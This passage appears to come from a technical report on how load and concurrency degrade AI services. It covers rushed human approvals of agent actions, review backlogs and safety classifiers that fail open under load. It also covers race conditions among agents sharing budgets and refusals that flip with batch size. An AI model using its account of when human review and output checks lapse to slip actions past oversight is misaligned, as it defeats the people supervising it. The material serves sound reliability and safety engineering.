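An AI agent that must ask a person before it deletes a file or makes a payment stops until somebody answers, like a car at a dark signal, so the same formula applies. Suppose one employee supervises 12 agents, each of which works for six minutes and then needs an approval. The table shows the effect of the time the employee spends on each request, with some random variation in both the working time and the approval time.

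| Time spent on each approval | Average time from request to answer | Agents standing idle | Approvals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 6 minutes | 6 | 59 |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 | 96 |
| 15 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.8 | 112 |

An employee who reads each request for a minute leaves half the agents idle. One who glances at it for 15 seconds gets nearly twice as much done, and the queue almost disappears. Remote assistants under pressure have the same incentive to rush. A company that tracks only waiting times would see an improvement, and its records would show that a person had approved every action. In a pilot with two agents, the employee could read everything carefully without delaying either agent, so the pilot would measure a quality of review that the full service might not sustain.

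Hurrying worsens people's judgment more on some tasks than on others, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own reviewers. It could add requests with known faults to the queue and compare the share that reviewers catch in quiet and busy hours. If they catch 90% in quiet hours and 60% in busy ones, the share of harmful actions they miss rises from 10% to 40%, even though they still decide every request.

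The robotaxi industry has a recent example of a wrong approval. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to a 2026 investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board that Markey's office cites. There is no indication that the assistant was rushed, so the case can't show that load caused the mistake. It does weaken the common reassurance that the software will reject bad advice, because an agent that asks a person when it is uncertain is poorly placed to notice that the person is wrong.

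Agents can also ask for help all at once. If thousands of them use the same website and it changes its payment page, they may all become uncertain and ask for help within minutes. Assigning each employee a fixed number of agents doesn't prevent overload, because that number is usually based on how often agents ask on an ordinary day.

### Backlogs of flagged conversations

When a safety check flags conversations for human review, the backlog can grow without limit because users keep talking whether or not anyone has read the earlier flagged conversations. A car or an agent stops asking while it waits, which limits the backlog of its requests.

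Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day and its classifier flags one in 1,000, or 10,000 a day. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can read 120 in six hours, so the service needs 84 reviewers. A pilot with 10,000 conversations a day would produce about ten flags, which one person could review in half an hour. If a new way of misusing the model spreads online and the flags double, the full service's backlog grows by almost 10,000 conversations a day and reaches nearly 70,000 after a week. Even if the flags then return to normal, the backlog is another week's work for the whole team, on top of the new flags.

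The company could have reviewers spend half as long on each conversation, which carries the same danger as hurried approvals, or it could use a model to select the conversations they read. Anthropic used a model to examine its 133 million unscreened contractor exchanges, and its staff had to read only 92 transcripts. There is hardly any alternative at that volume, but people then check only what the model selects. Reviewers can catch some of the model's mistakes if the company also gives them a random sample of the conversations the model did not select, and reserves time for that sample when the backlog is longest.

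## Requests that interfere through shared data

In the failures described so far, requests competed for a limited resource, such as a server's time or a reviewer's attention, and more capacity would usually have helped. In a race condition, requests corrupt one another's results by reading and changing the same data at overlapping times. This can happen even when servers are nearly idle.

### Ten agents and one spending limit

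Suppose a company lets ten AI agents buy things from one account with a limit of $1,000. Before each purchase, an agent's software reads the amount spent so far and checks that the purchase would stay within the limit. It then pays and records the new total. The total is $900 when each of the ten agents tries to spend $100. If they act one after another, the first purchase brings the total to $1,000 and the other nine fail the check. But if all ten read the total before any of them records a purchase, each reads $900 and passes the check. All ten then pay, and the company has spent $1,900.

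Every check was correct when it ran, because the account had room for another $100 at that moment. The mistake may not show in the records. If each agent's software adds $100 to the total on record when it finishes, the record reaches $1,900 and somebody may notice. If each agent's software instead writes back the sum it calculated earlier ($900 + $100), all ten write $1,000, and the account appears to be exactly at its limit.

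In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this error with three agents that shared a budget for calls to an AI model. The budget was 60 units and each call used 23, so it covered two calls but not three. In each of 30 trials without protection, all three agents passed the check and used 69 units in total. Khan wrote the faulty code for the experiment and chose settings that made the trials nearly identical, so the result shows how the error happens but is little evidence of how often. Developers do run into it, and 11 of the 110 reports and requests about overspending that Khan collected from public agent projects involve this pattern.

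The same code never overspent when the budget could cover all three calls. A pilot with a generous spending limit would therefore have missed the fault, no matter how many agents it ran at once.

### How collisions grow with traffic

Suppose *w* seconds, say 0.05, pass between reading the total and writing the new one. If requests for the same record arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per second, the chance that at least one other arrives in that time is 1 − exp(−*aw*). The expected number of collisions is this chance times the number of requests.

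| Requests per second | Requests per day | Chance of another request in the window | Collisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 864 | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 8,640 | 0.5% | 43 |
| 1 | 86,400 | 4.9% | 4,200 |
| 10 | 864,000 | 39% | 340,000 |

Traffic grows a thousandfold from the first row to the last, while collisions grow almost 800,000-fold. At low rates, ten times the traffic causes a hundred times the collisions, because there are ten times as many requests and each is ten times as likely to collide with another.

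Most collisions do no harm. In the spending example, they cause harm only when the account is close to its limit. If that is true 1% of the time, a pilot at the lowest rate would have one harmful collision about every 230 days, and the full service would have 3,400 a day.

The table applies to requests for the same record. If 1,000 customers have separate accounts and each sends 0.01 requests a second, total traffic is again 10 a second, but there are only about 430 collisions a day. The steep growth affects data that all users share, such as a company-wide limit or a pool of connections.

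AI agents can make the window much longer. An agent might read a balance, reason for 30 seconds and then pay. Even at 0.01 requests a second, the chance that another request arrives in that time is 26%. *Position* (2026), which calls for more attention to this problem, argues that long model computations bring back errors familiar from databases and that current benchmarks do not show them separately. A pilot with several agents on the same data could easily expose such collisions if somebody checks the final state of the data, but a pilot with one agent can't produce them.

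### Other people's data in ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI later traced the problem to a bug in the open-source software that connected its servers to Redis, which held frequently used data about users. The servers shared a pool of reusable connections, each of which worked like two queues, one for requests and one for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it.

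Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and the user got an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the server accepted the data even though it belonged to somebody else. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused many more requests to be canceled. During the next nine hours, other users may have been able to see the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in that period. OpenAI believes very few people's data actually reached someone else, because this required a user to open a particular account page or a misdirected email.

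The bug became a privacy problem only when different users shared the connections. A lone tester could have cancelled requests repeatedly without discovering the leak, because any leftover answer would have contained the tester's own data.

OpenAI attributes the cancellations to its server change and doesn't mention a surge of users. Overload could also cause cancellations, since programs often cancel requests that take too long. OpenAI enlarged the Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely at extreme load. It also added a check that the data Redis returns belongs to the user who requested it, which protects against other bugs that mix up users' data as well.

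### Loud and silent failures

The early test software for switching between AI providers, which mixed up conversations when many ran at once, had a race condition too. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) explains that the software kept all conversation histories in one shared store. Each task read a history, waited for a model's answer and then wrote the history back, so the last task to finish could erase what another had added in the meantime.

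The second provider's model recalled the fact from the start of the conversation nearly every time with five conversations in progress, but only about 28% of the time with 100, because it often received fragments of other conversations. Every request returned the success code. This error occurred only when conversations overlapped, whereas a gateway that drops the history when it switches providers does so even with one user.

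Pandey and Singh call a failure loud if ordinary monitoring detects it, for example through error codes, crashes or failed health checks, and silent if the service reports success although the content is wrong. By this definition, OpenAI's December 2024 outage was a loud failure, and a safety check that fails open and lets an unscreened answer through is a silent one. Pandey and Singh noticed their own race condition only because they were testing whether the answers contained the right facts.

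Pandey and Singh conclude mainly that the most severe failures are silent, but their evidence is thin. Two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent, and the catalogue doesn't measure how much harm any of the five did. They also did not rate severity separately, because they think it depends almost entirely on how easy a failure is to detect, so the conclusion is partly built into their classification. They found two of the five failures in their own tests and took the other three from reports about one gateway, LiteLLM. Their earlier paper describes the race condition as an artefact of their test software, so it never affected real users. Their employer's gateway business also gives them an interest in presenting lost history as a serious problem.

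Silent failures also don't always depend on load. The other silent entry is a LiteLLM bug that gave every tool call in an answer the same number, so the receiving program joined their contents into one unusable string. This could happen with a single user whenever a model called two tools at once.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

A race condition contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on software that sounded an alarm when important equipment changed state. *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that this software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the control system continued to collect mostly valid data, and the operators received no notice that the alarms had stopped. They discounted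 phone calls reporting trouble on the lines because their own system showed no problem.

FirstEnergy's alarm program had become stuck on one event, and unprocessed data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 2:41 p.m. Its programs, including the still-stuck alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup had received the fault along with the work, whereas BT's backup for emergency calls had been too small. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m. Their diagnostics showed all the expected programs running, but the alarms were still frozen. Nobody told the technicians about the missing alarms until 3:42 p.m. By then, three major power lines had failed after touching trees.

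GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the cause. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that two processes had been able to change the same data at the same time, and that the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The window for this was only milliseconds long. The engineers reproduced the failure by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms.

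The software had run for more than three million hours without triggering this bug. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with as much as one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software, so if all of them ran it around the clock, that rate would produce nearly one failure a year among them. This upper limit also assumes ordinary conditions, but the bug appeared during an unusual combination of events and alarms.

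A manager at GE Energy doubted that more testing would have found the bug. He may be right about longer tests, but the engineers' use of delays suggests that tests have a better chance if they force operations to overlap. The inquiry put most of the blame for the blackout on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. The silent alarm failure was one of several direct causes, and it deprived the operators of time to respond.

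### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to enforce the spending limit is with an atomic operation, which checks the limit and updates the total in one step that no other request can interrupt. For example, a single database command can add $100 only if the total stays within $1,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, checks the limit and reserves the amount in one step. Requests for the same record still go through one at a time, but if each takes a millisecond, waits stay short even at several hundred requests a second.

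A lock gives one request exclusive use of the data until the request releases it. Locks can protect several steps together, including work outside the database, but everyone else has to wait. If each request holds the lock for an average of 50 milliseconds, at most 20 requests a second can get through. The queueing model from the first section then gives these times:

| Requests per second | Utilisation of the lock | Mean time, including the wait |
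|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 56 ms |
| 10 | 50% | 100 ms |
| 18 | 90% | 500 ms |
| 19 | 95% | 1,000 ms |

If the software holds the lock while a model runs for two seconds, only one request that needs the lock can proceed every two seconds. Designers therefore try to hold the lock only while checking and reserving, and release it before the slow work begins. They also have to decide what happens when a request waits too long for the lock. If the request continues without it, the race condition returns when load is highest, much as requests go unchecked when safety checks fail open.

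Some programs reserve capacity for a request and never release it. *Failure Atlas* describes a counter that the LiteLLM gateway used to limit how many requests each customer's access key could have in progress. The gateway added one for each new request but did not always subtract it when the AI provider returned an error. The count eventually reached the limit, and the gateway then rejected all new requests made with that key, although none was in progress. An overloaded provider returns more errors, so heavy load would cause this failure sooner.

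Isolation avoids waiting by giving each user, conversation or agent separate data. It suits conversations because one user's history doesn't need to mix with another's. Pandey and Singh fixed their test software by giving each conversation its own copy. A spending limit is harder to divide. If ten agents split the remaining $100 into allowances of $10, they cannot overspend, but none can make a $100 purchase.

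*Concordat* (2026) describes agent software that splits budgets this way. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first one's budget, so the two agents can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, which increased the first agent's budget. A single tester could have found that mistake, because it didn't depend on timing.

In Khan's experiment, locks and isolation led to refused work. The protected versions had no way to determine how many units a call would use, so they estimated 31, more than the actual 23.

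| Protection | Budget | Agents allowed to proceed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Lock, reserving the estimated cost | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Separate allowances of 20 | 60 | None | 0 |
| Separate allowances of 33 | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

Two calls would have fit within the budget of 60, but the lock allowed only one because the estimates for the two totaled 62. With separate allowances, no agent had enough to cover the estimate for even one call. Better estimates reduce this waste, but the most accurate method Khan tested added about one to two seconds to each call. Tightening a limit for safety may therefore block or delay legitimate work, so operators should measure both effects under load.

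### Agents working on the same systems

When agents share files or servers, the data at risk is often much harder to list in advance than an account balance. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a live test cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of a program. Another had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services for the next release.

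The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. The second read the faulty version number before the first had repaired it, and used that number to build the copy. Both reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty and would have received real users' traffic at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the correct version. They never changed the same object, so assigning each agent its own objects to change would not have helped.

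Lyu and colleagues built ten such conflicts, each between two agents, and ran every one ten times under several methods of coordination.

| Method | Speed relative to taking turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restarting an agent after a conflict | 0.93 times | 83% more tokens |
| Notifying an agent, which then repairs its work | 1.4 times | 15% more tokens, about 5% of runs wrong |

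A deadlock occurs when each of two agents waits for a lock that the other holds, so one must abandon its work and start again. Agents are prone to this because they read widely before they act and so lock many objects. Lyu and colleagues designed the notification method, which kept most of the speed but depends on the agent's judgment. In five of 100 runs, the agent wrongly decided that a change did not affect its task.

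The 13% success rate comes from tasks chosen to make the agents conflict, so it doesn't estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in ordinary work. How often conflicts arise depends heavily on the task. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) ran six typical scenarios 100 times each and looked for agents that relied on outdated data. It found 90 cases in the one scenario where agents revised a shared workspace and none in the other five, so a test suite without that scenario would have missed them all.

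Larger teams of agents wait longer for locks. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, let agents coordinate their work through a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, with most of their time spent waiting. Cursor reported elsewhere that agents forgot to release the lock or tried to use it when they were not allowed to, and that more detailed instructions did not help. Having ordinary software enforce the correct use of a lock is safer than relying on each agent to remember the rules.

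Software that prevents conflicting changes to shared data can only protect data whose use it can observe. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that tracks what each agent has read and checks for conflicting changes before accepting an update. The system recorded no corrupted updates in 884,110 attempts, but Lyu and colleagues point out that 74% of the reads in one set of programming tasks took place where it could not observe them.

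To repair its work after a conflict, an agent must also be able to undo it. Payments and emails usually cannot be undone, so Lyu and colleagues make an agent wait before such an action until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished.

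## Model answers that depend on how requests are batched

A busy server can change a model's answer even when no data leaks between conversations. The server computes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the processor rounds numbers. Sometimes the rounding changes a word, and more rarely it turns a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

The effect is easiest to see at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time. Researchers often test models this way because they want repeatable results.

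### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

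Graphics processors have many cores, and a program called a kernel divides each operation among them. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how batch size affects this division, using a row of four numbers to add. If the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the row between two cores to keep both busy, and they compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If it holds four requests, there are enough rows to keep both cores busy without splitting any, so a single core adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

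A model can answer the same request differently because the server batches it with other requests, and the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers had blamed the variation on cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but a given batch produces the same result each time. When Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit.

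Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the differences come from the order in which the processor adds a request's own numbers. The content of the other requests isn't used in the calculation. The ChatGPT bug of 2023, by contrast, could show one user another user's data.

### From a near-tie to a different answer

Rounding shifts the scores of possible next tokens only slightly, so it can change the model's choice only when the top two are almost level. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), using a model with half a billion parameters. They compared its preferred next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first running each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 points (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of points where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running each text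 alone a second time produced no changes.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens changed in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In four of the five, the replacement token was always one of the top three candidates.

One changed token can alter the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and most changes of this kind are equally harmless.

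Changes in wording are common. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model on maths problems and gave it 256 questions. Its answers averaged only about 120 tokens, but 53.8% of them differed in at least one place between batch sizes of one and 32.

Unlike waiting times, these differences don't grow steadily with load. The typical shift in scores varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 shifted the scores at more than half of the points, but a batch of 32 produced no shift. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which a batch of 8 changed a model's answer to one prompt but batches of 32 and 128 did not. A repeat of the experiment did not reproduce the pattern. A developer who compares only two batch sizes could therefore find no differences and wrongly conclude that the service is stable.

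### Four studies of refusals

The main evidence on whether batching changes refusals comes from a workshop paper, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). It combines four studies, labelled A to D, all run at temperature zero.

Study A gave three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32. Some prompts, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, tested safety, and others tested capabilities such as general knowledge. An automatic scorer labelled each answer. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels, which suggested that safety was more sensitive to batching.

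Most of those changes were scoring errors. A reviewer read 63 candidates and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capabilities, so Study A gives little reason to think batching harms safety in particular. The correction also relies on one person's judgment, which no second reviewer checked.

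Study B extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (0.94 times as often), so the difference found in Study A did not appear in this larger sample. The rate of safety label changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. These rates are probably too high because Study B relied on automatic scoring. If the share of changes that were real was the same as in Study A, the most sensitive model's rate would be about 0.6%.

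A model's type of safety training did not help predict how sensitive it was to batching. The share of its answers whose text changed predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a label can change only if the text does. The share is still a useful screen because a developer can count changed texts without judging their content.

Study C tested whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's answers. It kept the batch size at eight, varied the other requests and found no overall effect. However, it could only have detected a difference of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate in Study A. The server records also confirmed that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Still, the result fits the explanation by Gond and colleagues, in which the content of the other requests does not affect the answers.

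The few changes that Study C did find leaned heavily towards unsafe answers, but the other studies don't show a consistent direction:

| Study | Changes towards unsafe answers | Changes towards safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, after correcting the scorer | 26 | 18 |
| B | 81 | 159 |
| C | 28 | 3 |

Study C's 31 changes are the total from three test conditions. If the same prompts changed in more than one condition, there are fewer than 31 independent observations. The lean toward less safe answers is a reason to record the direction of changes in future tests, but it doesn't establish that batching makes models less safe.

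Study D provides the best evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in Study A and reran them on one type of processor, first with standard kernels and then with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Labels changed for 22 prompts with the standard kernels and for none with the batch-invariant kernels, which also left the wording of every answer unchanged. Because Kadadekar chose these prompts for their sensitivity, 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often such changes happen in general. The experiment also used only the three small models and one version of the vLLM server.

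### Larger models and ordinary randomness

No other team appears to have repeated the refusal experiments, and there is no comparable test on a model of the size that large providers use. The closest thing to a replication is *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, a second paper by the same researcher (Kadadekar, 2026). Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens, which the main model then checks together. This can also change the rounding. In that paper, it altered the text in 9.34% of 2,859 comparisons but changed the safety label in only ten (0.35%). That rate, also from automatic scoring, is of the same order as in Study A. A further run used a 70-billion-parameter model, but there was no matching run of that model alone, so it can't show whether larger models behave differently.

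The Feynman answers show that the underlying mechanism occurs in large models. Chu and colleagues found no clear decline in token changes between their smallest and largest models. Larger models might still refuse harmful requests more decisively, with fewer near-ties when they decide whether to help. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small differences in early tokens can lead to a different line of thought. A model that reasons at length before deciding whether to help has many more chances to hit a near-tie. Only a direct test of refusals in such models could show which effect is stronger.

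Most chat services don't run at temperature zero, and deliberate randomness changes refusals far more than rounding does. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. Random seeds have no effect at temperature zero, so the 5.1% may partly reflect batching or inconsistent scoring.

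Rounding has little effect on a random choice between tokens. In the 16-bit format that many servers use, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a typical shift of about 0.08 in the gap between the top two scores. At temperature one, a shift of that size would change a 1% chance of picking the second-ranked token over the first to about 1.1% or 0.9%.

### How many prompts a test needs

Changes this rare are easy to miss. By the rule of three, a test needs about 3/*p* independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, where *p* is the share of verdicts that batching changes. For *p* = 0.16%, an exact calculation gives about 1,870 prompts. The table compares this with the uncorrected rates from Studies A and B.

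| Share of verdicts that change | Chance of seeing a change in 100 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Study A, corrected) | 15% | 1,870 |
| 0.51% (Study A, uncorrected) | 40% | 590 |
| 2.39% (most sensitive model in Study B) | 91% | 124 |

Each prompt needs at least two runs, one alone and one in a batch, so the first row requires about 3,740 answers per model. Someone also has to read the apparent changes, because nearly three quarters of those in Study A were false.

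Observing one change shows that changes occur, but not how often. To estimate a rate of 0.16% to within half its value, a developer would need about 9,600 prompts, which would produce around 15 real changes. A developer can find changes with fewer prompts by using ones close to the line between refusal and compliance. In a smaller repeat of Study A with such prompts, 1.68% of safety labels changed, more than three times the original share. These prompts help show whether a model is sensitive to batching, but they overstate how often its answers to other prompts will change.

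### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels remove the variation but slow the server down, because they can't choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. The cost depends heavily on the software and the model:

| Source | What the test compared | Standard | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Time for 1,000 short answers, 8-billion-parameter model | 26 s | 42 s, after improvements |
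| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second with 11 requests in progress | 931 | 415 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time for 300 requests with realistic lengths, 235-billion-parameter model | 37 s | 124 s |

In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but the server slowed down for all of them. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the group behind another widely used model server, reports that jobs took 34% longer on average in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

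Newer methods add less overhead. Chu and colleagues recompute a token in a fixed order only when the top two scores are close, which happened for 19% of tokens with Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fill every batch to the same size while the model generates text, and process each new prompt on its own. This at least doubled overall throughput compared with batch-invariant kernels, though it wastes computation when few requests are in progress. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout with "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026) shows how to run vLLM and SGLang in batch-invariant mode across several processors at close to normal speed.

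vLLM's batch invariance feature is still in beta, and operators have to switch it on, according to the vLLM documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It runs on recent processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

### Smaller than the effect of skipped checks

The corrected rate of 0.16% comes from test prompts that include many harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic. It doesn't measure the rate of harm in production, and Kadadekar does not claim that it does. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a service with ten million requests a day receives 1,000 harmful ones, and batching would change the verdict on one or two. Some of those changes would turn compliance into refusal. The model's answer to a request processed alone isn't necessarily the safer one, so batching may change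 which harmful requests the model complies with more than how many.

A calculation with unfavourable assumptions shows the relative size of the effect. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and the output check from the earlier examples catches 95% of the resulting answers when it has time to finish. Suppose also that every change caused by batching is towards compliance.

| Situation | Harmful answers reaching users, per million harmful requests |
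|---|---|
| No batching effect, no skipped checks | 500 |
| Batching changes 0.16% of verdicts | 580 |
| Check skips 1.8% of answers (80 a second) | 670 |
| Check skips 13.5% (90 a second) | 1,790 |
| Check skips 37% (95 a second) | 4,000 |

At 90 answers a second, skipped checks add about 16 times as many harmful answers as batching does, and at 95, about 44 times as many. Batching could matter more for an unusually sensitive model. With the 2.39% from Study B, it would bring the total to about 1,700, although this assumes that every automatically scored change is real and unsafe. Developers therefore have reason to measure their own model on the kernels and batch sizes they will use. Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first, since it has much larger effects and some servers could quantize more heavily at busy times.

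Removing the batching effect could make a service less safe if doing so uses up spare capacity. Suppose the output check is a language model and its operator switches on batch-invariant kernels. If each answer then takes 34% longer to check, as in the LMSYS tests, the check can handle about 74 answers a second instead of 100. When 70 answers arrive each second, the share that goes unscreened would rise from 0.25% to about 41% unless the operator added about a third more hardware.

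## Overload that continues after its cause is gone

In the earlier examples, an overloaded safety check recovers soon after traffic falls, but some systems stay overloaded. A one-minute surge can leave a service overloaded for hours after traffic returns to normal, because the overload keeps creating extra work. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure and describes a common pattern behind incidents that look very different.

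### Stable, vulnerable and failed

In this pattern, a system is stable, vulnerable or failed. A stable system recovers by itself from a temporary overload. A vulnerable system carries more load and works just as well on an ordinary day, but a large enough trigger, such as a surge of requests or a loss of capacity, can push it into the failed state. A feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, then keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has ended.

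*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a database behind a cache, which stores common answers so that most requests never reach the database. The database can answer 300 requests a second and the cache handles 90% of the traffic, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests go to the database and nearly all of them time out. A request that times out returns no answer to store, so the cache stays empty.

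Retries make this worse. If each client repeats a failed request once, the database receives 6,000 requests a second, 20 times its capacity. Even if the restart took only a few seconds, traffic would have to fall below 150 requests a second before the database could be sure of catching up. Operators accept the risk because running without the cache would take ten such databases, which is expensive.

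### A threshold for retries

Let *C* be the number of requests a system can handle per second and *r* the number of times a client repeats a request that keeps failing. In the worst case every attempt fails, so each request turns into 1 + *r* attempts, and *a* requests a second become (1 + *r*)*a*. The system can still work through them if

*a* < *C*/(1 + *r*).

The system is stable below this threshold and vulnerable between *C*/(1 + *r*) and *C*. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version, which replaces 1 + *r* with the largest factor by which an overload can multiply the work or shrink the capacity.

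| Retry policy | Attempts per request when all fail | Safe load if *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 100 |
| One retry | 2 | 50 |
| Three retries | 4 | 25 |
| Application retries twice, gateway repeats each attempt once | 6 | 17 |
| Retries limited to 10% of first attempts | 1.1 | 91 |

The output check from the earlier examples handles 100 answers a second. Suppose the gateway repeats a check once if it gets no verdict within 200 milliseconds, and lets the answer through if the second attempt also times out. At 70 answers a second, a single attempt times out 0.25% of the time. If the two attempts' delays were independent, both would time out only about 0.0006% of the time. The retry would look like a clear improvement in a pilot or in weeks of normal service.

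Then traffic rises to 120 answers a second for one minute. After about a second, the backlog is long enough that every check times out, and the gateway starts sending each answer to the check twice. By the end of the minute, more than 8,000 checks are waiting. Traffic returns to 70 answers a second, but every check still times out, so the gateway sends 140 checks a second and the backlog keeps growing. If traffic stays at 70 for an hour and then falls to 40, clearing the backlog takes about two more hours.

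During those three hours, around 560,000 answers reach users unscreened, each about 0.4 seconds late. Restarting the check at any point after the surge would empty its queue and end the failure almost at once, because the check can handle 100 requests a second and only 70 arrive. Discarding stale requests would also work in this simple model, which assumes that the queue is unlimited and that the check never detects when the gateway has stopped waiting.

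### What incident reports show

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Some later descriptions give the number as 22 because the researchers added a case from inside Twitter, where two of them worked.

Retries sustained the overload in more than half of the 21 public cases. At Spotify, extra logging for requests that had timed out increased the work of handling each failure. Hidden bugs and engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations, made up about 45% of the triggers. Load spikes contributed to about 35% of the cases, and 45% of the cases had more than one trigger. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

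The 21 cases are about 3.5% of the reports, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how common such failures are. Many reports leave out the details needed to recognise a sustaining effect, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausible. Metastable failures seem to account for a larger share of severe outages. By the researchers' count, they caused at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade.

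Engineers at Twitter triggered the failure by running a load test on a busy day. Jobs queued up in a core service and filled its memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that programs no longer need. This slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue. The engineers reduced the load three times, but the service stayed below its target for many minutes until they restarted it. The test exposed the weakness but also caused an incident in a live service.

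### AWS in October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in northern Virginia that began with a race condition. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans to keep DynamoDB's DNS addresses up to date, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them independently.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. This is the same kind of mistake as ten agents approving purchases from an outdated total.

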